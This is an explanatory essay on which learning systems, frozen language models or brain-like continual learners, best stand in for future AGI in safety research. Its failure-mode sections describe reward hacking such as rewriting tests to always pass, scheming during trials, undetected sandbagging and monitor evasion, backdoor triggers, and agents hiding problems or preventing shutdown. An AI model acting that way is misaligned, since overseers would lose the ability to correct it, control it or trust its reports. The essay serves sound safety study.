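# Which Learning Systems Should Stand In for Future AGI in Safety Research

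## What a proxy for AGI is and how the candidates differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including long projects without help. AI safety researchers want to know, before anyone builds such a system, how developers could build it without losing control of it. An engineer who doubts a bridge design can load a scale model until it breaks, but these researchers have no AGI to test.

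A proxy for AGI is a learning system, existing or only described, from which researchers draw conclusions about future AGI. Scott Garrabrant (2018) used the word this way in *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI*, and argued that researchers need proxies because there is no superintelligent AI to test, and by the time there is one it will probably be too late.

Today's language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the obvious candidate because researchers can already experiment on them. The other candidate is humans, the only learners known to have founded companies and invented whole sciences without outside help.

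### Why safety work needs an assumption about learning

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that researchers can't stay neutral about how AGI will be built until it is closer, because they need a basic model of how developers will build AI to design effective ways to reduce its risks. The plan therefore assumes that the current paradigm (learning and search, with ever more computation and data) will stay dominant for the foreseeable future.

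If AGI comes out of training, its trainers need a signal that distinguishes good actions from bad ones even when the system is more capable than they are. The plan therefore invests in amplified oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. That signal will be expensive to produce, and during training it will cover only the situations that training includes, so the plan adds monitoring after release and training on cases that provoke failures.

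The same assumption determines what the plan leaves out. The plan addresses the danger that a system will pursue an unintended goal in unfamiliar situations, but defers the danger that a system's goals will shift because its reasoning has given it new concepts. In 2025 DeepMind's researchers thought such shifts were remote, partly because AI was so much worse than people at learning new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI. That evidence has since weakened, because newer models score much higher on the benchmark's first version. A good puzzle score doesn't show that a system's goals will shift, though, and the researchers had other reasons for the deferral. They also called for continued monitoring of how well AI learns new skills on the spot.

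A wrong guess about how AGI will learn can misdirect safety research. If AGI keeps learning after release, a laboratory that focused on testing finished models will have certified a system that may no longer exist in that form after a few months of use. Years of research into how the brain produces kindness may be of very little use if AGI turns out to be a better language model. DeepMind acknowledges in its plan that research on future problems may yield remedies that prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary.

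A proxy that gives false reassurance is worse than one that wastes research effort. Garrabrant warned that current machine-learning systems are not very smart, so a safety method may look sound only because the systems under test lack some ability that AGI will have. Researchers who use humans as the proxy are continually tempted to assume that AGI will have human goals, which it has no particular reason to share.

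Researchers have also used other proxies. Some theorists study ideal utility maximisers, imaginary agents that always take the action with the highest expected score. The best known, AIXI, is a mathematical model that no computer could run in full. Such models can describe systems far smarter than any that researchers can observe. Evolution is another proxy, since blind selection once produced general intelligence. Researchers have also used programs that learned to play games by trial and error, such as DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered chess and Go without being given the rules.

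In *Anchor weights for ML*, Jacob Steinhardt (2022) weighted each candidate by how much he relied on it: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems, 2 for thought experiments, 0.5 for evolution and 0.3 for humans. He gave humans a low weight because they are a single example. He also thought it indefensible to rely almost entirely on either current systems or thought experiments. A commenter objected that future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others, so a weight means little unless it is tied to a specific question. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to compare language models and people one question at a time, which requires defining some terms.

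### One bookkeeping assistant, three kinds of learning

A small firm might want a neural network to keep its books. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that store what it has learned. Training changes the weights, and three standard kinds of training differ in the information they use to determine those changes.

In supervised learning, the firm supplies past receipts, each labeled with the right answer, which is the account under which a human bookkeeper filed it. The network predicts an account, and a rule called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the network gives "travel" a probability of 0.2 and the receipt was for travel, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Once training has raised that probability to 0.9, the loss is about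 0.1. Strictly speaking, this procedure involves no reward, because the network takes no action that has consequences and its predictions are compared with answers already on file.

Self-supervised learning drops the human labels. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Steven Byrnes describes hiding part of the data and training the system to predict it from the rest. This training too minimises a loss. The firm could feed in old ledgers and letters with the next word or figure hidden each time. Any document supplies its own answers, so examples cost the firm almost nothing. Byrnes, a safety researcher who reasons about AGI mainly from the brain, quotes the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who compares intelligence to a cake in which self-supervised learning is the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. Those proportions may not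 hold for a system that has to act as well as predict.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the assistant by scoring the results of its actions, without showing it the right ones. The assistant posts entries, chases late payers and closes the month, and a reward function scores the outcome, for example by giving one point for every account that balances on the last day. Training makes behaviour more likely when a high score follows it and less likely when a low score does.

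The points arrive at the end of the month, though, while decisions come up throughout it. Many RL systems therefore also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. The value V(s) of a situation s approximates the expected sum of the rewards that come after s. The firm writes the reward function, but the value function is an estimate that the system learns and keeps revising, and it can be wrong.

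The candidates also differ in when they learn. The firm can buy an assistant that a developer trained once, in some mixture of these ways, and then froze. If the tax authority later changes a rule, the assistant can read a memo about the change and apply it while the memo is in its context, but its weights stay the same. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes this as the normal arrangement in deep learning, where a model is trained, released, and never learns again.

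The firm can instead have an assistant that learns on the job. Every closed month and every correction from the accountant changes its weights a little. This is continual learning, and human bookkeepers do it without thinking about it. The assistant can improve with experience, but nobody has tested it in its present form.

### Five questions about the two models

The frozen assistant is a small instance of fixed-objective training, the model of AGI as a network that developers train on objectives they specify, then freeze and release. An assistant that gained its skills and aims through its own experience, steered by built-in drives, and never stopped learning would be an instance of another model of AGI, human-like learning. Byrnes (2025) calls this kind of system "brain-like AGI" in *Foom & Doom 2* and contrasts it at length with language models. The comparison below mostly follows his.

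| Question | Fixed-objective training | Human-like learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where does competence come from? | Mostly from imitating human text; RL then favours some of the learned patterns over others | From the agent's own trial and error under reward; it learns facts by watching people but doesn't automatically copy them |
| Who writes the reward? | The developers, often by training a second network on human judgements | The developers, as code for built-in drives; in people, the genome |
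| When does learning stop? | At release | Never |
| How does the system choose plans? | It produces the steps that training has made likely | It imagines plans, rates them with its learned value function and carries out the one it rates best |
| Can it form concepts absent from its data? | Perhaps within a session, but nothing lasts in the weights until developers retrain it | Yes, and each new concept stays in the weights as material for the next |

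On Byrnes's account, people have a fixed reward function, as language models do. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, he holds that the human brain runs a form of reinforcement learning whose reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He traces all human desires, including compassion and the wish for justice, directly or indirectly to that function. A person is born with it, much as a language model enters training with an objective that somebody else chose. The source code of a human-like AGI would have a slot for a reward function, which its developers would have to fill.

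The slogan is also wrong about language models. Their first training stage teaches them to predict text using a loss on hidden words, with no reward in the RL sense.

The systems differ in how much of their behaviour comes from the reward. Byrnes calls RL from human feedback "a gentle thumb on the scale" because it selects among behaviours that the network already learned from text. A human-like learner has to use reward to build its whole repertoire from nothing. He adds that this difference may fade if developers keep scaling up the RL stage of language models, in which case he would worry about those models more.

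The two assistants differ mostly on the other four questions. If both receive an invoice of a kind neither has seen before, such as one for carbon credits, the frozen assistant files it roughly where human bookkeepers have filed similar things. The human-like assistant considers several treatments and posts the one from which it expects the most reward. If the auditor objects in June, the objection changes the human-like assistant's weights. After some years, this assistant may have developed an expense category that no textbook contains, and may use it to devise others.

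Byrnes's doubts about whether language models can build up ideas in this way concern how developers set them up. A person who sees that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, but a released model can drop it only until the session ends. DeepMind's plan limits its scope in a similar way. It describes strong learning within a session, the kind that yields novel concepts, as something that people can do but that its own approach doesn't address.

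The answers can also occur in other combinations. For example, a developer could take a language model, whose competence comes from human text, and let it keep learning while it works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists online training after deployment among its techniques, although it otherwise works within the current paradigm. This hybrid would match language models on some rows of the table and people on others, so anyone making a safety argument about it would have to specify which rows the argument depends on.

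### Four ways the assistant could go wrong

The simplest failure is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the reward function as written but defeats its purpose. The firm gives a point for every account that balances, so the assistant makes them all balance by moving every unexplained difference into a suspense account, the part of a ledger for items awaiting explanation. Real cases are similar. Byrnes mentions a boat in the video game *Coast Runners* that got a high score in a way its designers never wanted. He also describes a coding system that earns points when its program passes certain tests, and can get those points by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. Human feedback can also be gamed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that, for agents that run on language models, it may reward the appearance of correctness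 instead of a finished task.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns an aim that fits the training cases but departs from the intended aim in new ones. It can happen even when the reward function is faultless. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that the system remains competent in the new cases but pursues the wrong aim. Suppose an assistant is trained to pay invoices, and every invoice in training comes from an honest supplier. "Pay what the firm owes" and "pay whatever looks like an invoice" then get the same score. The assistant may have learned either aim, and its response to the first forged invoice will show which.

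One way to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking is to check how the reward function would score the bad act. The suspense-account trick is reward hacking because it scores well. Paying a forger is goal misgeneralisation because it scores badly, though the score arrives only after the money is gone. An assistant that no longer learns will pay the next forger too, whereas one that learns on the job can correct itself. Byrnes therefore thinks goal misgeneralisation is a narrower worry for human-like learners than researchers accustomed to language models suppose. He makes an exception for irreversible acts and for cases where the agent deliberately avoids trying something and so never finds out that its estimate was wrong.

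Scheming is behaving well to gain the chance to pursue a hidden aim later. A scheming assistant would file every receipt perfectly during its trial period to earn the authority to make payments, then divert the money. Unlike the suspense-account trick, this requires an aim that outlasts the trial, some grasp of its own situation, and the ability to plan. Scheming is also very hard to detect by watching behaviour. Byrnes argues that training on human approval can remove rude or incoherent conduct, but that it strengthens both lasting good conduct and good conduct that precedes a betrayal, because the two look the same.

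Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour or aims through continued learning. It can happen without a hidden aim or any single bad decision. Suppose the managers thank the assistant for finishing month-end work quickly and complain when it queries a receipt. Each month it queries slightly fewer, and by the second year it queries none, though no single update would have alarmed anyone. An assistant with frozen weights can't drift in this sense. (DeepMind's plan uses "goal drift" more broadly, to include shifts that arise while a model reasons, with its weights unchanged.) For a human-like learner, this kind of change is inherent in the design. Byrnes writes that even if an AGI has good intentions at one moment, "it becomes a different AGI as you run it".

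## AGI as a network trained on a fixed objective

The frozen bookkeeping assistant works much like today's commercial language models. Many safety researchers treat this kind of system as their best guide to AGI, partly because they expect the same methods to produce AGI and partly because they think any other starting point would be guesswork.

### Why start from existing methods

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RL from human feedback, argued against guesswork in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital. Supervised learning and RL dominated the field at the time, but many researchers expected unsupervised learning, which needs no labels or rewards and includes self-supervised learning, to overtake them. Some hoped that this would also solve much of the safety problem, because a system that learned its own concepts from raw data might end up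 with the same concepts as people, and its developers could then just tell it what they wanted.

Christiano advised against counting on that. He wrote that nobody had much idea what future unsupervised learning would look like, and that "specific assumptions about it are likely to be wrong." He preferred to assume only that developers can train a system to do well at tasks they can give feedback on, and that future systems will do this in more domains and with less data.

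Christiano's example is a network that learns to recognise which scenes contain humans. If people label the training scenes, a more capable network will match those labels more closely, including the ones people got wrong. Christiano thought researchers shouldn't rely on a future system learning which scenes really contain humans until they knew more, though an optimist might expect it to. The difference between matching the labels and learning the truth matters little for spotting humans in pictures, but it could matter a great deal for a concept like "good" or "what the owner of the firm wants".

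He also had practical reasons. Researchers can run experiments on existing methods, and the results will be most useful if AGI arrives surprisingly soon. Existing methods may also survive as components of whatever replaces them. Christiano has also argued that if the most likely design for AGI has probability p, knowing the true design in advance would speed up safety research by a factor of at most 1/p, even if every design needed completely different safety work. At p = 0.25, that is a factor of four. This limit is reassuring only if researchers can already study a design that has a decent probability.

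Christiano presented this as advice about research, without making a strong prediction about machine learning. The advice has held up fairly well. The optimists were partly right, since self-supervised learning became the foundation of the field and language models follow ordinary instructions. But Christiano had also allowed for systems that learn useful representations without labels and then need supervised training to behave usefully, which is roughly how developers now make language models.

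Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* forecasts that the current paradigm will continue, and argues for this mainly over the period to 2030. The paper considers two ways this assumption could fail. Progress could stall before AI becomes dangerous, or a rival approach could take over.

They argue against a stall in progress by pointing out that the computation used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, while better algorithms had doubled the effective computation of language models every eight months. They found no clear reason for these trends to break by 2030. They also argue against a rival approach taking over, because the industry has already committed its money, hardware and trained staff to the current one, and few investors will fund an unproven alternative while the current approach keeps producing results. They admit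 that rising training costs weaken this second argument by making a cheaper method more attractive.

A stall in progress would do little harm to their plan, because the dangerous systems wouldn't arrive. They write that if a rival approach took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate.

DeepMind's assumption that the current paradigm will continue covers more than language models. Its researchers count deep RL combined with search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, as part of that paradigm. Their examples of rival paradigms are systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human brains. An agent that learned by trial and error and planned with its own value function could easily fit their definition of the current paradigm. So even if the paradigm continues, AGI may not be a frozen language model. Their plan concentrates on that kind of system because they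 separately decided to focus on foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) and on safety measures that developers could add to today's training at short notice. They made that decision because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

### How developers train a language model

Developers begin with pretraining. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss for a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on is

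L(θ) = −Σₜ ln p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ is the probability that the network gives to the token that actually came next. This is the same negative logarithm as in the receipt example, added up over every token. Grammar, facts and common patterns of argument all help with prediction, so the network picks up a good deal of each.

A network trained only in this way continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore usually also use supervised learning to train it on examples of good answers. The resulting network is the reference model, written π_ref.

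Next they need a reward function for qualities that nobody knows how to write as code, such as helpfulness. They show people two answers, A and B, to the same request x and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, on the assumption that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,A) − r(x,B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, so the loss is about 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The reward model learns the reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgement, and it makes further mistakes on answers unlike any they compared.

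Then comes RL. The language model, now written π, produces an answer y to each request, and training adjusts its weights to maximise

E[ r(x,y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where E means the average over requests and over the model's own answers. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Developers include it because the reward model is most trustworthy for answers similar to those that people compared.

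The size of β determines how much the reward can change. If training found the best possible solution, the probability of each answer would be

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the trained model is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer as the other. With β = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely. In both cases, any answer that had zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training. Byrnes's picture of RL as a gentle thumb on the scale therefore fits a large β much better than a small one.

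Developers also use RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that have to pass tests. Code scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, so developers don't have to train a reward model. In one common method, the language model tries the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Flattery can't raise the score, but the code tests only what its author thought to include.

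Finally, the developers freeze the weights, test the model and release it. Leading systems are still developed in these stages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports alignment improvements that range from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers during RL.

### From a flawed reward to seeking power

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain how this kind of training could produce a dangerous AGI. They imagine a single network that developers pretrain on a large dataset and then train by RL, mostly on human feedback, across a wide range of computer tasks until it outperforms people on most of them. They assume that training stops at release, partly to describe the failures before analysing remedies such as further training.

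The path that Ngo and colleagues describe starts with a misspecified reward, one that doesn't match what the developers want. Researchers had already observed this problem by 2022. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot claw for grabbing a ball, and the system learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like a grab. Language models had also learned to write text that scored very well with the reward model but poorly with human readers. In their March 2025 revision, Ngo and colleagues added a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke into its own test environment to get hidden information it needed for a task.

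Next, the system develops situational awareness, the ability to use facts about itself and its training when it chooses what to do. This doesn't imply consciousness. The system could then behave well where its supervisors are likely to look and exploit the reward only where they aren't. Punishing the bad behaviour that supervisors catch might then teach it which kinds they miss.

In 2022 this was mostly conjecture, and early tests of whether language models knew basic facts about themselves were inconclusive. In the conference version of the paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) report that GPT-4 got 85% of such questions right, where guessing would have got about half. They also gave GPT-4 ten news articles and asked whether each could have been in its pretraining data. It sorted all ten correctly, but when they removed the dates, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers. Ten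 articles is a tiny sample, but later work also suggests that models know things about their training. By 2025 Betley and colleagues had shown that models can describe habits they acquired in training even though no training text described those habits. A model that knows some facts about its training won't necessarily use them to mislead anyone. But Wen and colleagues (2024) found that more RL from human feedback made models better at convincing people that false answers were correct, which shows that training can reward a model for exploiting what it knows about people.

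The path then requires goals that reach beyond the training tasks. Ngo and colleagues define a goal as a set of outcomes that a system represents internally and consistently chooses plans to bring about. They expect capable systems to learn broad goals because broad concepts work in more situations. For instance, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French.

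A broad goal could be a good one, such as honesty, but bad goals may earn reward just as reliably. If reviewers often believe something false, a system gets more reward for being convincing than for being truthful. The system might also learn to pursue the recorded score itself, or something that tends to accompany success. For example, a bookkeeping assistant does better on many tasks when it has more money and wider access to the firm's accounts, so training could reinforce acquiring both.

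This was conjecture in 2022, and much of it still is. There is evidence from toy settings. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open boxes with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with plenty of keys, the agent kept collecting far more keys than it could use. But Ngo and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that it was still an open question whether large networks plan towards goals of their own.

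A system with almost any large goal has a reason to seek power, because money, influence and continued operation would help it achieve that goal. It also has a reason to scheme, by behaving well until it is released. Suppose that training rewards action a\*, while the system's own goal favours action b. A system that considers only the present does b and gets a low reward, so training changes it. A system that plans ahead does a\* throughout training and gets high rewards, so training does little to change its goal, and it can switch to b after release.

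When Ngo and colleagues first published, the support for this was largely theoretical. Turner and colleagues (2021) had proved that optimal agents with randomly chosen reward functions tend to seek situations that keep many options open. The theorem doesn't establish what a trained network will do, because developers don't pick reward functions at random and training doesn't produce optimal agents, although later proofs cover some suboptimal agents. Pan and colleagues (2023) then found that the language models they trained to maximise the score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. By September 2026 OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Scheming requires this ability, but the finding doesn't show that Astra has a hidden goal. Across the whole path, the evidence is strongest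 for the flawed reward and much weaker for the later steps, which carry most of the danger.

### The research that follows from this model

If human feedback shapes what an AGI becomes, improving that feedback is an obvious place to start. DeepMind's researchers want a training signal as good as the one a person would give if they understood every reason for the system's answer and had unlimited time to reflect. One approach is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. If one copy hides a false entry in a ledger, for example, the other earns reward by exposing it. The method could fail if both copies have the same bad goal and each does better by not exposing the other. It also helps only if training still optimises for the judge's verdict.

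Testing before release depends on the freeze, because the model that passes the tests has to be the model that customers get. For now, developers can often use tests of a model's abilities to argue that it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's researchers expect that argument to stop working soon. Their next option is to have a team prompt or retrain the model to attempt harm, then see whether the safeguards stop it. Developers also test how models behave without such provocation. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

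Behavioural tests can miss a problem that appears only under rare conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that someone can train a model to fail whenever it receives a secret trigger, and that detecting whether such a trigger exists can be computationally infeasible. This is a good reason to study a network's internals, which is called interpretability. When the weights are frozen, researchers can examine the same network for months and repeat every measurement. They can also edit the weights. When Meng and colleagues (2022) did this to change particular facts in a language model, its answers to many different prompts changed to match. DeepMind's researchers hope that such methods will one day expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, but in 2025 they said the methods could not yet do this. The work will apply to AGI only if AGI's internals are similar enough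 to those of the networks studied for the same tools to work.

Researchers can also deliberately build misaligned models, called model organisms after the mice and fruit flies of biology. They give a model a known bad aim and then check whether their methods can find or remove it. If a method fails on an aim the researchers planted, developers have reason to distrust the method. Success is harder to interpret, since an aim that arises by accident in ordinary training may look quite different from a planted one. The approach assumes that AGI will get its aims from the same sort of training.

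Reading a model's written reasoning depends directly on this picture of AGI. Language models can write out their steps in ordinary language before they answer because they learned from human text. A system that learned mostly by trial and error might not do this. The written steps also aren't always the real ones. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern. DeepMind's researchers say developers may want to avoid training a model against its monitor, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though largely in tests where researchers told the model to evade monitoring.

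### Does this describe AGI or only today's products?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it describes a product companies already sell rather than future AGI. An AI that runs a research programme for ten years might have to keep learning and form concepts that nobody has taught it. Researchers would then learn little about the system they are worried about from tests on frozen models.

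People who favour the fixed-objective model mostly reply that it is the only one they can experiment on. Research on situational awareness, a step in the path described in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, supports them. In 2022 nobody knew much about situational awareness in language models, and within three years several groups had measured it. No comparable research programme exists for a human-like AGI, because nobody has built one.

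The reply is a little too strong, since psychologists often experiment on human learners. But they can't train the same person a thousand times with different rewards, undo a year of their experience, or measure every connection in their brain. Researchers can do the equivalent of all three with a neural network.

Experiments on a system can guide work on AGI only if the results carry over to more capable systems. DeepMind's researchers therefore assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general ability won't jump sharply as long as computation and research effort grow gradually. If this is right, a safety method that is going to fail should start to show problems on a model only somewhat more capable than the last, while developers can still fix it. The assumption is about progress relative to these inputs, not calendar time, so if AI speeds up AI research, the steps could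 stay small but follow one another too quickly for people to react. DeepMind's researchers accept this and say that AI may have to take over more of the safety work to keep up.

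## AGI as a system that learns as people do

Byrnes doesn't expect results from language models to carry over to AGI. He thinks developers will reach AGI with an algorithm that learns much as the human brain does.

### What people can do without outside help

In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes judges that today's language models are far from being able to found a company without help and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. They can answer hard exam questions and do parts of this job, but people have to assign the parts and keep the project on track. If humans worked like that, Byrnes writes, they would need other intelligent beings to keep giving them tasks. But humans have built companies, gone to the moon and, over thousands of years, developed language and science from scratch without such help.

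So at least one kind of learning algorithm can do all of this, and Byrnes sees no reason why a computer couldn't run a similar one. Some critics reply that a brain achieves little without society. He answers that billions of AGIs could cooperate too, and that the group would itself count as an AGI, though one that needs a lot of chips. Others hold that intelligence needs a body. Byrnes mentions the writer Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had quadriplegia all his life and still won acclaim for his work, and adds that developers could give an AGI a robotic or virtual body.

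This is a good argument that human-like learning can produce AGI. It doesn't show that engineers will work out the algorithm soon, or that language models won't reach AGI first by a different method. Byrnes forecasts that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could take more or less time.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses "brain-like" to describe a machine-learning system that uses the same algorithmic tricks as the brain, in a form nobody has invented yet. He doesn't mean a copy of somebody's brain or a network that imitates the electrical pulses of neurons, and the system needn't have human drives. He expects its safety problems to resemble those of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, more than those of a chatbot.

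### Learning from experience instead of human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton reach a similar forecast by a different argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton developed some of the earliest RL algorithms. They argue that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. Human data also doesn't contain theorems and technologies that no one has discovered yet. An agent that acts and observes the results generates its own data, which improves as the agent does.

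Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then produced about 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks proofs. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also think that human judgement limits what an agent can learn. If reviewers score a bookkeeping assistant's proposals before anyone tries them, they will mark down good methods that they don't understand. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure consequences such as profit, exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. A person's report can also be a grounded reward if it concerns a result. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which an expert could only guess from the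 recipe.

An agent that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each view by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton want agents to test their ideas in the same way, over streams of experience that last for years. The agents would use a world-model, which is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions.

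AlphaProof supports only part of this argument. Software can check each of its attempted proofs exactly, but no comparable check exists for a business plan. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL agents never progressed from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect newer agents, which can use computers as people do, to make that step. Their proposal also has more in common with language models than it first appears. AlphaProof began with human proofs, the proposed agents may use a language model to help plan, and Silver and Sutton count adaptation within a session as learning even if no weights change.

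Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is taking a purer approach. It uses no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its main investors. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that the company aims to build superintelligence through RL and raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed investment ever. One of the new cofounders, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes Silver describing the goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge."

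Silver plans to place agents in simulations where they learn to pursue goals and work together, but he gave few details in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. If the company uses no human data, its agents would learn by trial and error as people do, but without parents or teachers, so they would have less contact with human knowledge than any child has.

AMI Labs is one of Ineffable's competitors, and the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen links it to Yann LeCun in *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker*. LeCun described his own design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent uses a world-model to predict the results of its actions and picks the actions with the lowest expected cost. Developers build in an intrinsic cost, which training can't change and which serves the same role as pain or hunger. A trainable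 critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Apart from the sign, the intrinsic cost is a reward function and the critic is a value function, so LeCun's design is closely related to Byrnes's.

### The parts of a brain-like AGI

Byrnes starts from neuroscience, dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, mainly the cortex, begins life with nothing useful in it, much like a network with random weights, and acquires all its content through experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the drives and reflexes that evolution built.

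A bookkeeping assistant built this way would have a world-model that covers the firm's suppliers, its bank and what tends to follow an unpaid invoice. It would build this model by predicting what it will observe next and correcting its errors. To make a decision, the assistant imagines a plan, the world-model predicts the outcome, and the value function rates that outcome. If the rating is poor, the assistant considers another plan. After it acts, the reward function in the steering part scores what happened. Engineers call this family of designs actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic is the value function.

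Temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton introduced in 1988, trains the value function by comparing each estimate with the one that follows it. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the error in its first estimate is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The agent then adds a fraction α of this error to V(s).

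Suppose the assistant has an unexplained gap in its accounts mid-month and values that situation at 5. It phones a supplier and learns of a missing credit note. The firm gives no points until the month ends, so r = 0, but the assistant values its new situation at 8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. With α = 0.1, the value of the first situation rises from 5 to 5.22. The assistant has learned something about phoning suppliers without any reward that day. Over many such steps, the points from the end of the month raise the values of decisions made weeks earlier.

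The steering part can't easily reward anything subtle, because the agent learns the patterns in its world-model by itself and they have no labels. A programmer who wants to reward honesty towards customers would need to find the patterns for "customer" and "honesty", which don't exist before training and have to be picked out from millions of others afterwards.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that even the wish for justice begins in the steering part. He points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. He also cites research on rodents that found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression and others that control parenting. The rodent findings are better evidence because the MuZero example shows only that this type of algorithm needs a reward to develop goals, and critics dispute, among other things,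 whether the cortex runs such an algorithm.

Many of those critics are evolutionary psychologists. Byrnes says that most of them, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. These three hold that evolution gave the mind specialised modules. Other critics describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that would give a newborn's cortex useful abilities. Researchers who side with Byrnes include Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, and Jeff Hawkins, who distinguishes an old brain from a new one.

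This dispute matters for safety because, if Byrnes is right, human kindness comes from a fairly small set of innate circuits, which researchers might one day describe and programmers might copy. If much of the cortex's content is also innate, copying those circuits may not be enough. The dispute matters less to the question of whether an artificial agent could learn from scratch, since MuZero already does so in games.

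### What can go wrong when the reward is code

Language models usually interpret a request sensibly, and Byrnes thinks this is mostly because they imitate human text. An RL agent built from scratch has a reward function written in code and no human habits to help it infer what the programmer meant. One program that learned to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game indefinitely. Byrnes argues that no principled line separates such a loophole from a brilliant solution the programmer hadn't thought of, so developers who want an agent to find brilliant solutions will also get one that finds loopholes.

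Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, applies this to an example from Silver and Sutton. A user asks for help getting fitter, and the agent's reward becomes a function of the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise without end and prevent anyone from switching it off.

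Developers already fix milder problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the training environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing impressive products, until agents become very good at planning in the real world. Such an agent can foresee that its developers will edit it if they notice a problem, and can plan around them as it would any other obstacle. Its best plan may be to hide the problem. The method would then fail after years of successful fixes.

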